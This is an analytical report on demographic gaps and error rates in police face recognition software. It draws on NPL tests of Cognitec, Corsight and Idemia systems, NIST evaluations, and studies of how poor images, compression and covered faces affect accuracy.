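The National Physical Laboratory estimated this effect by giving different weights to its non-mated searches. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.70. The last two columns give the shares of top-ranked candidates, all of them wrong, who were Black women and who were White men.

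| Mix of probe images | Searches that return somebody | Black women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from the six groups | 34% | 37% | 4% |
| As in the census for England and Wales | 15% | 15% | 16% |
| As in police arrests | 13% | 9% | 29% |

With equal numbers of probes from each group, Black women were about nine times as likely as White men to be the wrong candidate. When the mix of probes matched the mix of arrests, White men were about three times as likely as Black women to be the wrong candidate. The laboratory concludes that the mix of probes can affect how equitable the results are more than algorithmic bias does.

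That conclusion is about how often each group's images appear in the results, and it does not make individual searches fairer. At this threshold, a search for a Black woman who is not in the database returned somebody in 71.6% of cases, compared with 8.4% for a White man. Black women make up 1% of the arrest mix but 9% of the wrong candidates. White men outnumber them among the wrong candidates because police would search for many more White men.

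The imbalance also depends on the threshold. With no threshold and equal numbers of probes, Black women made up 20% of the wrong top candidates and White men 13%. A higher threshold reduces false positives for every group, but most for the groups whose scores are already low, so the remaining false positives are more unequally distributed.

### A smooth curve and a yes-or-no verdict

Live face recognition shifts the risk to people walking past the camera, because an alert can lead an officer to stop them. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of the same 401 volunteers, recorded as they walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Each volunteer made about ten walks, nearly 4,000 in total. The laboratory later ran the video through Corsight's software with a watchlist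 of 180,000 images.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR, all | FPIR, Black women | False alerts | People with a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 5.02% | 48 | 27 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 2.67% | 21 | 10 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 0.83% | 7 | 3 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 0.33% | 2 | 1 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 |

Corsight's thresholds are on a different scale from Cognitec's. The overall FPIR roughly halves with every 3.5 points:

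FPIR(T) ≈ FPIR(T₀) × (½)^((T − T₀)/3.5).

On a logarithmic scale, the false-alert rate falls in nearly a straight line as the threshold rises. Lowering the threshold by 15 points increases the number of false alerts about twentyfold, but there is no threshold at which the software suddenly starts to fail. The increase looks abrupt only on an ordinary scale, where the rates at thresholds above 55 are too small to see.

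At thresholds of 50 and 55, Black women face false alerts at roughly the rate that the volunteers as a whole would face if the threshold were eight or nine points lower. The FPIR for Black women at 55 matches the overall rate at about 47, and their FPIR at 50 matches the overall rate at about 41. However, the rates for Black women are based on few people.

Police watchlists are much smaller than 180,000 images, so the laboratory scaled the FPIR down in proportion and assumed that the TPIR would stay about the same. At a threshold of 55, the predicted FPIR is about 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 images and about 1 in 57,000 with 1,800 images. These predictions assume that the smaller watchlists have the same mix of people as the large one.

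The laboratory then judged whether the software was "equitable" at each setting. It counted the software as equitable if the differences between groups were not statistically significant. If the differences were significant, the laboratory checked whether the worst-affected group had an FPIR above 1 in 1,000, the limit the College of Policing suggests for most live deployments.

With 18,000 images, the software passed at a threshold of 55, where the differences between groups were not significant. It failed at 50, where they were significant and the predicted FPIR for Black women was 0.267%, or about 1 in 375. Yet that rate was only about three times the rate at 55, much as the smooth curve predicts. With 1,800 images, the software passed at 45 and failed at 40, where the predicted FPIR for Black women was 0.103%, barely over the 0.1% limit. The verdicts give an operator a usable rule, but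 the jump from "equitable" to "not equitable" comes from the criteria rather than the software.

The laboratory also found no statistically significant differences in missed matches between demographic groups at a threshold of 55. The TPIR ranged from 86% for White men to 94% for Black men, and it varied slightly more between days and places.

### Does "no significant difference" mean equal treatment?

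The "equitable" verdict at a threshold of 55 rests on seven false alerts from three people: an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. The group rates imply that the woman set off five of the seven, so the software mistook her for somebody on the watchlist in about half of her walks. Three people are too few to reveal a difference between groups unless it is very large.

Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a significance test can provide evidence against equality but never for it, because the test assumes that there is no difference and measures how surprising the data would be if that were true. People still often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of equality. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* adds that a real effect can also give a non-significant result if it is hard to detect with the number of subjects available.

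The Corsight results at 55 don't show whether Black women and White volunteers have the same risk of a false alert or whether the risk for Black women is many times higher. One of the 60 Black women had a false alert, so the true share of Black women who would have one in about ten walks could be anywhere from almost zero to 9%, at 95% confidence. None of the 168 White volunteers had one, so by the rule of three their true share could be up to 1.8%.

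At thresholds of 61 and above, there were no false alerts, and the laboratory again called the software equitable. For the 60 Black women, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/60, so up to 5% of Black women could still be prone to false alerts against a watchlist of this size. If the true share were 2%, a group of 60 would include none of these women about 30% of the time. An operational watchlist is much smaller, so the share of women affected should be lower, but the test remains equally weak evidence that the groups are equal.

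At a threshold of 55 and with 18,000 images, the predicted false positive identification rate for Black women is 0.083%, or about 1 in 1,200, just inside the limit of 1 in 1,000. The standard error is as large as the estimate because only one woman had any false alerts, so the true rate could easily be over the limit. The laboratory's criteria did not require a check because the difference between groups was not statistically significant.

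The laboratory's own guidance, *Biometric Testing Best Practices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002), recommends at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one, and at least 11 for a margin of 50%. It also warns that these rules and the rule of three are too optimistic when the same people are tested repeatedly, since ten tries by each of 100 people give less certainty than one try by each of 1,000. The seven alerts at 55 are fewer than either minimum, and five of them came from the same person.

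Pete Fussey, a professor quoted in Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, made the same objection to an earlier NPL test of NEC's live system. London's Metropolitan Police had said the system showed no statistically significant bias at a threshold of 0.6 or higher, but Fussey pointed out that this claim rested on only seven false matches. At lower thresholds, the system falsely matched significantly more Black subjects than Asian or White subjects.

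An *equivalence test* would suit the question better. The tester decides how large a difference would matter in practice, then checks whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. In Halsey's example, a researcher treats any difference under ten heartbeats per minute as unimportant, and can conclude that two conditions are equivalent only if the data rule out a larger one. For live face recognition, the largest acceptable difference could come from the College of Policing's limit. Under the current criteria, a smaller test is more likely to find software equitable because it is less able to detect a difference. Under an equivalence test, a smaller test would be less likely to do so, and a vendor or police force would have to recruit enough volunteers to pass.

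The results at thresholds of 45 and 40 give better evidence about what happens at 55, because there were enough false alerts to make the differences clear. The FPIR for Black women was 4.2 times the overall rate at 45 and 3.5 times at 40. At 50 and 55 it was about five times the overall rate. Since the overall rate declines smoothly, there is no reason to think that the gap vanishes where significance tests stop detecting it. At 55, Black women probably still have several times as many false alerts as the average volunteer, but with a watchlist of 18,000 or fewer the alerts are rare for everyone. The Home Office says the replacement for Cognitec's software can operate "with no significant demographic variation in performance", which calls for the same caution because a gap can exist without being statistically significant.

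## Which face recognition systems show demographic gaps, and what causes them?

Demographic gaps vary widely between face recognition products. Some make false matches 100 times as often for one group as for another, while a few show no gap that testers could detect. However, much of the public debate cites *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested a different technology, commercial software that labels a face as male or female.

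### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two existing collections of test photographs. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, so a good average score on either could hide many errors on darker faces. The researchers therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, and the researchers called the first three "lighter" and the last three "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company.

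The table shows the share of each group that received the wrong label.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Picture quality could have caused part of this gap, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African members, who included people of all skin types and whose portraits were consistent in pose and lighting. The three products still mislabelled between 24% and 36% of the darker women, and no more than 6% of any other group. The researchers suggested that people with darker skin might more often have facial shapes or styles of dress and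 hair that were rare in the training data. They could not test this, because the companies did not disclose their training data.

These error rates are a poor guide to identification, where different groups may have the most errors. In NIST's tests on US police mugshots, for example, the algorithms missed fewer matches for Black people than for any other group.

### What NIST found in 2019

That result comes from Grother and colleagues, whose report was the first to measure demographic gaps in database searches as well as in one-to-one comparisons. NIST ran the 189 algorithms, which came from 99 developers, on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were mugshots, visa photographs, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures of travellers at the US border. Only the mugshots had race recorded, so for the other images the researchers used country of birth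 instead, choosing 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

False match rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, and gaps appeared even in the good-quality application portraits. Rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults. Among the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rate.

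The rates of missed matches usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and the worst-affected group depended on the photographs. Asian and American Indian people had the most missed matches in the mugshots, while people born in Africa and the Caribbean had the most in the border pictures. Grother and colleagues attribute this difference to image quality. Police take mugshots with equipment set up to photograph people of every race well, but border officers work quickly and in poorer conditions. Aging may also explain the mugshot result, because some groups may have had longer gaps between their two photographs.

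Two sets of algorithms did not follow the general pattern for false matches. Several from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for White faces. Some search algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia, had no detectable demographic gap in false matches.

A search can even out false matches because it gives the algorithm information that a single comparison lacks, namely how the probe image scores against everybody else in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025, notes that some developers use this information to adjust the scores. A simple adjustment would be

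adjusted score = (s − m) / d,

where s is the original score, and m and d are the mean and standard deviation of the probe's scores against other people. Suppose that one group's scores are all one standard deviation too high, a shift that multiplied false matches by 43 in the earlier example. Subtracting m removes the shift, and both groups then have the same false match rate. In a mixed database only people similar to the probe would have unusually high scores, so a real system would have to estimate m and d from those people. The adjustment isn't available to a phone lock, which has only one face to compare.

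### How far have the gaps narrowed?

NIST now publishes a running table of demographic results for database searches. The test database holds pictures of about 350,000 people from Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia, and the search images are good portraits. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who aren't in the database return a false match, then tests the other groups at the same threshold.

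In one of NIST's examples, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times as high, so about 40% of their searches return a wrong person. With another algorithm, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women.

The database itself accounts for part of the 200-fold gap, since it contains 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women. To allow for this, NIST calculates

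implied FMR = FPIR / n,

where n is the number of people in the database who belong to the same group as the person searched for. On this measure the gap for East Asian women shrinks to about 60-fold. For other groups the correction works the other way. The database has only 10,675 West African women, and NIST gives an example in which their implied false match rate is about 60 times that of Eastern European women and 125 times that of Eastern European men. With another algorithm, it is only about four times that of Eastern European women. The formula assumes that all false matches fall within the group and that the algorithm makes separate one-to-one comparisons, so it does not suit algorithms that adjust their scores.

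Some one-to-one algorithms have equally wide gaps. NIST set the threshold for an algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics so that the overall false match rate was 0.003%. At that threshold, the rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, a 220-fold difference.

The gap between groups has narrowed for customers of some developers, but not across the market. In slides from 2022, Grother still called the differences in false match rates "massive", even with cooperative subjects, though he noted that some search algorithms had small ones. According to slides from December 2025, some developers have addressed the gaps since 2019, but leading algorithms still generally produce more false matches for Asian and African faces, women, the old and the very young. Grother and colleagues refused to average results across algorithms because a customer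 normally uses only one, so no single figure can summarise the change.

### The algorithm for the UK's new national service

One of those customers, the Home Office, has chosen an Idemia algorithm for a new national service that will search police images. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same 401 volunteers and the same numbers of searches as the laboratory's test of the older Cognitec software. The two products' thresholds are on different scales, so the table pairs settings at which they returned at least one candidate in a similar share of non-mated searches.

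| Software and threshold | TPIR, all | FPIR, all | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| Idemia, 2212 | 100% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| Cognitec, 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| Idemia, 1860 | 100% | 10.0% | 15.6% | 7.8% |

At the looser pair of settings, Black women had about 24 times the FPIR of White men with Cognitec's software and twice the FPIR with Idemia's. The smaller gap may still be real, because Black women had the highest rate, or tied for it, at every Idemia threshold that produced false matches. At a threshold of 2010, for instance, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, although the differences across the six sex and ethnicity groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

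Police would have no reason to use such low thresholds for good photographs. The highest score that any volunteer got against a wrong person was 3051, and the lowest against the right person was 3981. Any threshold between these scores gave a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of zero for every group. Cognitec's software had no such threshold, because the one that removed its false matches also made it miss 8% of the people who were in the database.

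An error-free test does not guarantee error-free police searches, but Idemia's scores leave more room for error than Cognitec's did. Between thresholds of 1860 and 2343, the FPIR fell from 10% to 1%, halving about every 145 points. If it kept falling at that pace,

FPIR(T) ≈ 1% × (½)^((T − 2343)/145),

it would be about 0.004% at a threshold of 3500. With the 19 million images that police hold, it would rise to about 0.4% by NIST's formula, and to about 3.5% at a threshold of 3052, the lowest that worked perfectly in the test. These figures extend the trend well beyond the scores the laboratory observed. On the other hand, NIST found in 2019 that the false positive rates of several search algorithms without detectable gaps hardly grew with the database, so the formula may exaggerate the increase.

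The perfect result also leaves out one comparison, because the laboratory excluded a pair of identical twins among the volunteers from its analysis of non-mated searches. The twins scored as high against each other as two pictures of the same person do. The algorithm still never took either twin for the other when both were in the database.

The quality of real probe images is a greater uncertainty. According to the Home Office's *Summary* of the Idemia test, these images typically come from security cameras, phones, dashboard cameras, doorbells and social media. The test, however, used the same clear photographs as the Cognitec test. The laboratory warns that poorer images can shift the scores and may require a different threshold.

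Such a shift might not affect everyone equally. At a threshold of 7727, the algorithm found 96.0% of the White men in the database, 95.3% of the Black men and 90.2% of the Black women. The difference between Black men and Black women was statistically significant. Suppose that poor images lowered the score of every correct match by about 4,200 points. A threshold of 3500 would then miss people at the same rates as 7727 did in the test, including nearly 10% of Black women. Nobody has shown that scores fall uniformly, but a gap could reappear in this way at a threshold that worked perfectly on good photographs.

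Using no threshold, as investigators often do, would also bring back a gap. In searches where the right person was absent, with equal numbers of probes from each group, 19% of the people at the top of Idemia's lists were Black women and 12% were White men. For Cognitec, the figures were 20% and 13%, almost the same, even though Idemia's algorithm is much more accurate.

### What causes the gaps?

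Grother and colleagues measured the gaps but did not try to explain them. NIST later attributed missed matches largely to poor photography and changes in appearance, and false matches to algorithms that score some groups' faces as too similar, even in excellent photos. Experiments support much, but not all, of this explanation.

**Training data.** NIST says that a group's scores can shift if the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from that group. The best evidence for this in the 2019 report comes from the Chinese algorithms, whose developers presumably had more East Asian faces to train on. Those algorithms' results also make it unlikely that East Asian faces are simply harder to tell apart. But NIST did not see the training data, and a developer's location is only a rough guide to it.

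In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained their own networks on datasets with different proportions of men and women. Training on equal numbers of each did not produce equal accuracy for men and women. A shortage of women in the training data therefore cannot fully explain women's higher error rates, and collecting more pictures of women may not remove the gap.

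**Skin reflectance and cameras.** *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of cameras done for the US Department of Homeland Security. The researchers photographed 363 volunteers with eleven commercial systems and compared the pictures using one matching algorithm. People whose skin reflected less light tended to get lower similarity scores against their own stored pictures and took longer to photograph. Measured reflectance predicted these results better than self-reported race.

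The effect varied between the eleven systems and almost disappeared in the most accurate one. All of them used the same matching algorithm, so the variation must have come from how they captured the images. A buyer could therefore reduce missed matches for darker-skinned people by choosing a better camera. The study measured only scores between pictures of the same person, so it does not show whether a better camera would also reduce false matches.

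**Brightness.** *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) found that photos of two different people were more likely to be falsely matched when both faces were underexposed or both were overexposed. Such photos show less detail, so the algorithm has fewer differences to work with. Lighting can therefore contribute to false matches as well as missed ones, so NIST's division is too simple. But lighting is unlikely to be the main cause of the gaps, because NIST found 100-fold gaps in well-lit portraits, and many of the groups with high false match rates, such as East Asians, do not have especially dark skin.

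**Hair and visible face.** Hair covers the forehead or cheeks more often in pictures of women than in pictures of men. Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy Explained by Hairstyles, Makeup, and Facial Morphology*, selected test images so that the same amount of face was visible for both sexes. Women's higher rate of missed matches shrank, and balancing makeup use reduced it further. Even with these controls, the researchers found signs that pictures of two women are inherently more alike than pictures of two men, which would explain false matches between women.

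Grother and colleagues cite a Department of Homeland Security study of a leading commercial algorithm. The algorithm's false match rate was about 100 times as high for pairs of people of the same sex, age and race as for random pairs. A vendor that tests on random pairs could therefore advertise a rate of one in a million when the rate among people who share those traits is one in 10,000.

Such similarity exists within every group, so it can't by itself explain why one group has more false matches than another. That gap arises when the algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in one group than in another, because of either their anatomy or what it learned in training. The reversed pattern in Chinese algorithms suggests that training causes at least some of the differences between races. Anatomy is a more plausible cause of the differences between sexes, because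 women have more false matches in most algorithms and datasets, and balanced training did not equalise accuracy.

### Can better algorithms and settings solve the problem?

Both supporters and critics of face recognition cite the 2019 NIST report as evidence. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), by ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, emphasises that the most accurate search algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups. Joy Buolamwini, co-author of *Gender Shades*, called the report "a comprehensive rebuttal" of vendors who say bias is no longer an issue, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*.

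The report supports both statements, since the institute was describing what the best developers had already achieved and Buolamwini was describing most of the 189 algorithms. The effect on the public depends on which algorithms organisations use. The Security Industry Association argues that many of the poor performers in NIST's tests are early prototypes that are unlikely to reach the market. That is plausible for new purchases, but organisations also keep old software. British police were still searching with an outdated Cognitec version years after NIST had found algorithms without a detectable gap. In recent slides showing steady gains in accuracy up to 2026, Grother lists the use of a "legacy algorithm" as a risk.

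The choice of match threshold can help even when an algorithm has a demographic gap. NIST advises operators to choose a threshold that keeps false matches acceptably rare for the worst-affected group. At that threshold, a weak algorithm misses many of the people the operator is looking for, but Idemia's missed no additional people in the British test. False matches become rare for every group, though not equally rare.

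Critics of this view object to the test images, which Canmetin and colleagues, quoted in NIST's slides, call "overly ideal compared to real world conditions". NIST replies that its images do not include every kind of poor quality, but that large gaps in false matches appear even without poor quality. It says poor images may widen or narrow those gaps, depending on the algorithm, and that researchers have not yet established which. NIST accepts that poor images cause missed matches, and that they can cause more for some groups than for others. For example, a camera may underexpose dark skin or photograph a tall person's face at an angle.

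NIST's reply is convincing for algorithms that show a gap in good portraits, since those images are enough to reveal the problem. It is less convincing for algorithms that show no gap, because they may still perform unequally on blurred or badly lit pictures. Whether Idemia's algorithm does so is an open question. The company says in Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* that it is in the top tier for fairness in false positives, but NIST's demographic test also uses good portraits as probes.

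The Home Office's *Summary* says that the recommended settings will draw on the laboratory's evidence and other sources, and that the Home Office will monitor fairness in use. It adds that police can consider changing the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy". British police have already abandoned a stricter threshold once, for Cognitec's software, after it reduced the number of searches that produced leads. If investigators find that a threshold of 3500 rejects too many of their camera images, police will have the same reason to lower it.

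## How do poor images and covered faces affect face recognition?

Police often search with a frame from a security or doorbell camera, in which the face may be blurred, tiny, turned away or partly covered. Such an image gives the algorithm less detail to compare, so two pictures of the same person get a lower similarity score. The right person may then score below the match threshold, or below a stranger. Poor images can also change the scores between different people, and whether they mostly cause missed matches or false ones depends on the balance between the two effects.

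### Sunglasses, blur and low resolution

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of poor images and covered faces in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*. They took 15,088 studio photographs of 1,262 White men and women and used a phone app to add dark sunglasses, leaving the rest of each picture unchanged. They also blurred the originals and shrank them to 37 by 37 pixels, choosing levels that harmed recognition about as much as the sunglasses did. Then they searched unaltered pictures from earlier sessions for a match to each person's altered picture.

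The table shows roughly how many standard deviations each change moved the men's scores with one of the two algorithms. The women's results were similar.

| Change to the probe image | Shift in same-person scores | Shift in different-person scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| Blur | 2.77 | 0.21 |
| 37 by 37 pixels | 2.75 | 0.26 |
| Sunglasses and blur | 5.14 | 0.60 |
| Sunglasses and 37 by 37 pixels | 4.60 | 0.51 |

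Most of the accuracy loss came from lower scores for pairs of photographs of the same person. Sunglasses in a sharp photograph reduced the algorithm's accuracy as much as strong blur did, although the photograph looks good to a person.

A match threshold can turn such shifts into a cliff. Suppose that same-person scores have a normal distribution and that the threshold is 3 standard deviations below their mean, so that a search finds 99.9% of the people in the database. If sunglasses lower the mean by 2.83 standard deviations, the share falls to

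Φ(3 − 2.83) ≈ 57%.

With both sunglasses and blur, the match rate is Φ(3 − 5.14), or about 1.6%, whereas either change alone leaves more than half of the matches.

The loss is smaller when no threshold is applied. When sunglasses were the only change, the right person's scores remained largely separate from strangers' scores, so most searches would still rank the right person first. Real sunglasses may reduce accuracy more than those added by the app. Tian and colleagues compared the two on an older set of photographs and found that real sunglasses lowered the scores further, perhaps because they reflect light.

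### How poor must an image be?

*Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* tested three open-source algorithms on mugshots with increasing blur and decreasing resolution. Past a certain level of blur, or below a certain resolution, the algorithms ranked a stranger above the right person far more often.

Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, give figures for specific levels of image degradation. Using AdaFace, an algorithm designed to cope with poor images, they searched for 2,123 Black men in databases of mugshots, once with each man's other photographs in the database and once without. They set a threshold using good photographs and kept it fixed as the probe images got worse. For comparison, they also found the best threshold for each level of quality,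 which an operator could not do because it requires knowing which people are in the database.

The table shows the share of searches in which the top score reached the threshold. The database held two photographs each of 12,926 men.

| Probe image | Fixed threshold, man in database | Fixed threshold, man not in database | Best threshold, man in database | Best threshold, man not in database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
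| Original | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Blurred | 33.0% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 9.0% |
| 18 by 18 pixels | 33.0% | 0.0% | 89.5% | 10.8% |
| 14 by 14 pixels | 0.9% | 0.0% | 64.4% | 34.9% |

A face 18 pixels wide has about six pixels between the eyes, and one 14 pixels wide has about five. The photographs in the National Physical Laboratory's test of the police database software had about 200 pixels between the eyes. Two thirds of the matches disappeared at six pixels with the fixed threshold. With the best threshold, performance held up fairly well at six pixels but fell steeply at five.

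The fixed threshold failed because the scores had fallen. The best threshold was 0.495 for the original photographs, about 0.37 for the blurred and 18-pixel ones, and 0.32 for the smallest. An operator who keeps the threshold that suits clear photographs will make almost no false matches but miss nearly everybody in the smallest images. Lowering it finds more of the right people but also accepts a third of the men who aren't in the database. Even when the man was in the database, the top result at 14 pixels was the right man in only 66% to 84% of the searches that reached the best threshold, across the study's nine databases.

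These levels do not transfer directly to other studies. Researchers measure blur in pixels, so the same number means less blur in a larger picture. Tian and colleagues matched a blur of 4.6 to a resolution of 37 by 37 pixels, while Pangelinan and colleagues matched a blur of 4 to 18 by 18. Both groups also degraded good photographs in only one or two ways at a time. Real camera images combine blur with poor light, an odd angle and compression, and recognition may fail on them at higher resolutions.

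### Do poor images widen demographic gaps?

In *Impact of Blur and Resolution*, severe blur and low resolution produced a much larger gap between men and women than between African-American and Caucasian people. Even with good photographs and equal numbers from each group, the distance d′ between AdaFace's same-person and different-person scores was smaller for women, at about 6.4 for both groups, than for Caucasian men (8.1) or African-American men (9.0). If blur moves everyone's scores by a similar amount, strangers will start to outrank the right person for women before they do for men.

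Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, tested more kinds of damage by varying contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle and resolution. They generated 50,000 artificial faces with StyleGAN3, an image generator, so that they could alter one property at a time. In each of 256 rounds, they drew a database of 167 faces with roughly the racial and sex mix of the US population. They then searched it with 167 altered faces, 83 of people in the database and 84 of people who were not. They kept the match threshold the same throughout.

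Missed matches increased as the images got worse, most of all with blur and low resolution. Changes in brightness and contrast had less effect. Asian and Black women generally had the most missed matches, and the gaps between groups widened as image quality fell.

False matches mostly followed the opposite pattern. They were most common near the original image quality and became rarer as the images got worse, and the gaps between groups also shrank. Black women tended to have the highest rate and White men the lowest. However, low contrast and excessive brightness could produce many false matches. According to the paper's discussion section, both kinds of error increase with degradation, but this contradicts the paper's results. The results are more believable, because false matches also disappeared in the experiment by Pangelinan and colleagues when the threshold stayed fixed.

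The study design probably understates how often real searches miss a match. Each artificial person had only one original picture, so a search for someone in the database compared a damaged picture with its own undamaged version. In a real search, a suspect's mugshot may be years older than the camera image. However, the researchers made the software process images in which it could not find a face, which may have added errors that another system would avoid by rejecting the image.

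Cuellar and colleagues conclude that even under the worst conditions, face recognition is much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. Their experiment gives weak support for this because false matches accumulate as a database grows, and the UK's police database has more than 100,000 times as many images as theirs.

In all these experiments, only the probe image was poor. Wu, Albiero and colleagues found that if the database also contains poor images, a shared defect such as underexposure can lead the algorithm to rate two strangers as similar. Pangelinan and colleagues cite their group's 2026 study of searches in which both the probe and database images were poor, which has "decreasing accuracy and increasing demographic disparities" in its title. They also note that systems with near-perfect results on good images can return the wrong person in over 20% of searches when the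 probe image, the database images or both are poor.

### Compression and head angle

Compression may remove details that a face recognition algorithm needs, even if aViewer might not notice the loss. Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, tested this for the face recognition company Innovatrics. They compressed face pictures to 1,024 bytes or less, small enough for a barcode on an identity document, and compared the faces one to one. Their main measure is the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

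The table gives this rate for the four largest ethnic groups in Color FERET, a set of controlled portraits, using the weakest of the four main algorithms.

| Group | Uncompressed | WebP | JPEG | JPEG 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.28% | 0.48% | 0.86% | 5.19% |
| Hispanic | 0.31% | 0.53% | 1.40% | 7.43% |
| Asian | 0.87% | 1.27% | 1.68% | 7.67% |
| Black | 0.98% | 1.42% | 2.30% | 9.85% |

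JPEG 2000 compression raised the rate of failed matches by 8.9 percentage points for Black subjects and 4.9 for White subjects, so the gap between them grew from 0.7 points to 4.7. The ratio of the two rates fell from 3.5 to 1.9 because the rate for White subjects had been so low. The added points are the more useful measure for travellers whose documents fail to match, since they give the number of extra failures per 100 comparisons.

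Those extra failures are mainly missed matches. Hurtik and Sochor also measured the gap in false match rates between the four groups, using one threshold for everyone, set so that 1% of comparisons between different people would match. The gap was 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points without compression, depending on the algorithm, and 1.4 to 2.6 with JPEG 2000.

On a second set of photographs, taken in uncontrolled conditions, JPEG 2000 compression multiplied the gap between skin tones by 11 to 20 with three of the algorithms. That set contains only about 105 people, and repeatedly resampling them gave a range of 4.5 to 47 for one algorithm, so the effect is real but its size is very uncertain. Errors did not rise steadily with darker skin, since the darkest skin tone was among the easiest to recognise.

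Shrinking an image file can suddenly make face recognition much less accurate. With one of the stronger algorithms, the equal error rate on the portraits saved as JPEGs rose from 0.25% at 1,024 bytes to 33.4% at 512 bytes. The gap between ethnic groups also grew, from about 0.5–1.4 points to 8–12 points. Converting a compressed image to another format can also increase errors. Converting from JPEG XL to HEIF, both modern formats, raised the equal error rate by 16 to 21 points, though most other conversions between modern formats raised it by less than about one point.

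Such tiny files are unusual outside identity documents, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary photographs. Innovatrics also promotes its own compression method in the paper, but the comparison of existing formats does not depend on it.

Head angle made little difference in the same portraits until compression removed detail. Without compression, the equal error rate was zero for frontal faces and 0.67% for profiles. With JPEG 2000 compression, the rates were 2.35% and 5.18%. These figures come from comparing frontal pictures with frontal ones and profiles with profiles. A police search usually compares a face at an angle with a frontal mugshot, which is harder. Cuellar and colleagues simulated this by turning the artificial heads, and found large increases in missed matches in every group.

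### The same software on different days

Operators of live systems can't choose the image in advance. When the National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's live software, the share of volunteers' walks that led to a correct match varied between filming days, even though the threshold stayed at 55.

| Date in 2022 | Place | Volunteers | TPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Oxford Street, London | 71 | 84.2% |
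| 14 July | Oxford Street, London | 60 | 91.0% |
| 16 July | Oxford Street, London | 89 | 85.4% |
| 28 July | Piccadilly Circus, London | 136 | 93.3% |
| 13 August | Queen Street, Cardiff | 45 | 91.2% |

The variation is statistically significant (p = 0.001) and appeared even on a single street. For comparison, lowering the threshold from 60 to 45 raised the overall true positive identification rate (TPIR) by only 7 points.

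The laboratory warns that the mix of volunteers differed between days, with more Black subjects on 28 July than on the other days. The five groups add up to the 401 volunteers in the study, so each day's result comes from different people. Some of the variation may therefore reflect differences between the volunteers rather than the light or the street.

Ethnicity and sex probably do not explain all of the 9.1-point difference in true positive identification rate (TPIR) between days. Even if one day had included only Black men, the group with the highest TPIR, and another only White men, the group with the lowest, the expected difference would be 7.8 points. The overlap between group and day also weakens the comparison between groups, since Black men may have had a high TPIR partly because many of them walked on a day when recognition was easier.

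All five days were bright and sunny, and several volunteers wore sunhats or sunglasses. Rain and winter evenings could widen the range.

### Can better checks prevent the errors?

An operator could measure the quality of a probe image and refuse to search with a bad one. In experiments by Pangelinan and colleagues, changing the image quality moved accuracy by tens of points, while changing the make-up of the database moved it by only a few. At 14 by 14 pixels, even with the best threshold, searches correctly showed whether a man was in the database only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so refusing such searches would lose few reliable leads.

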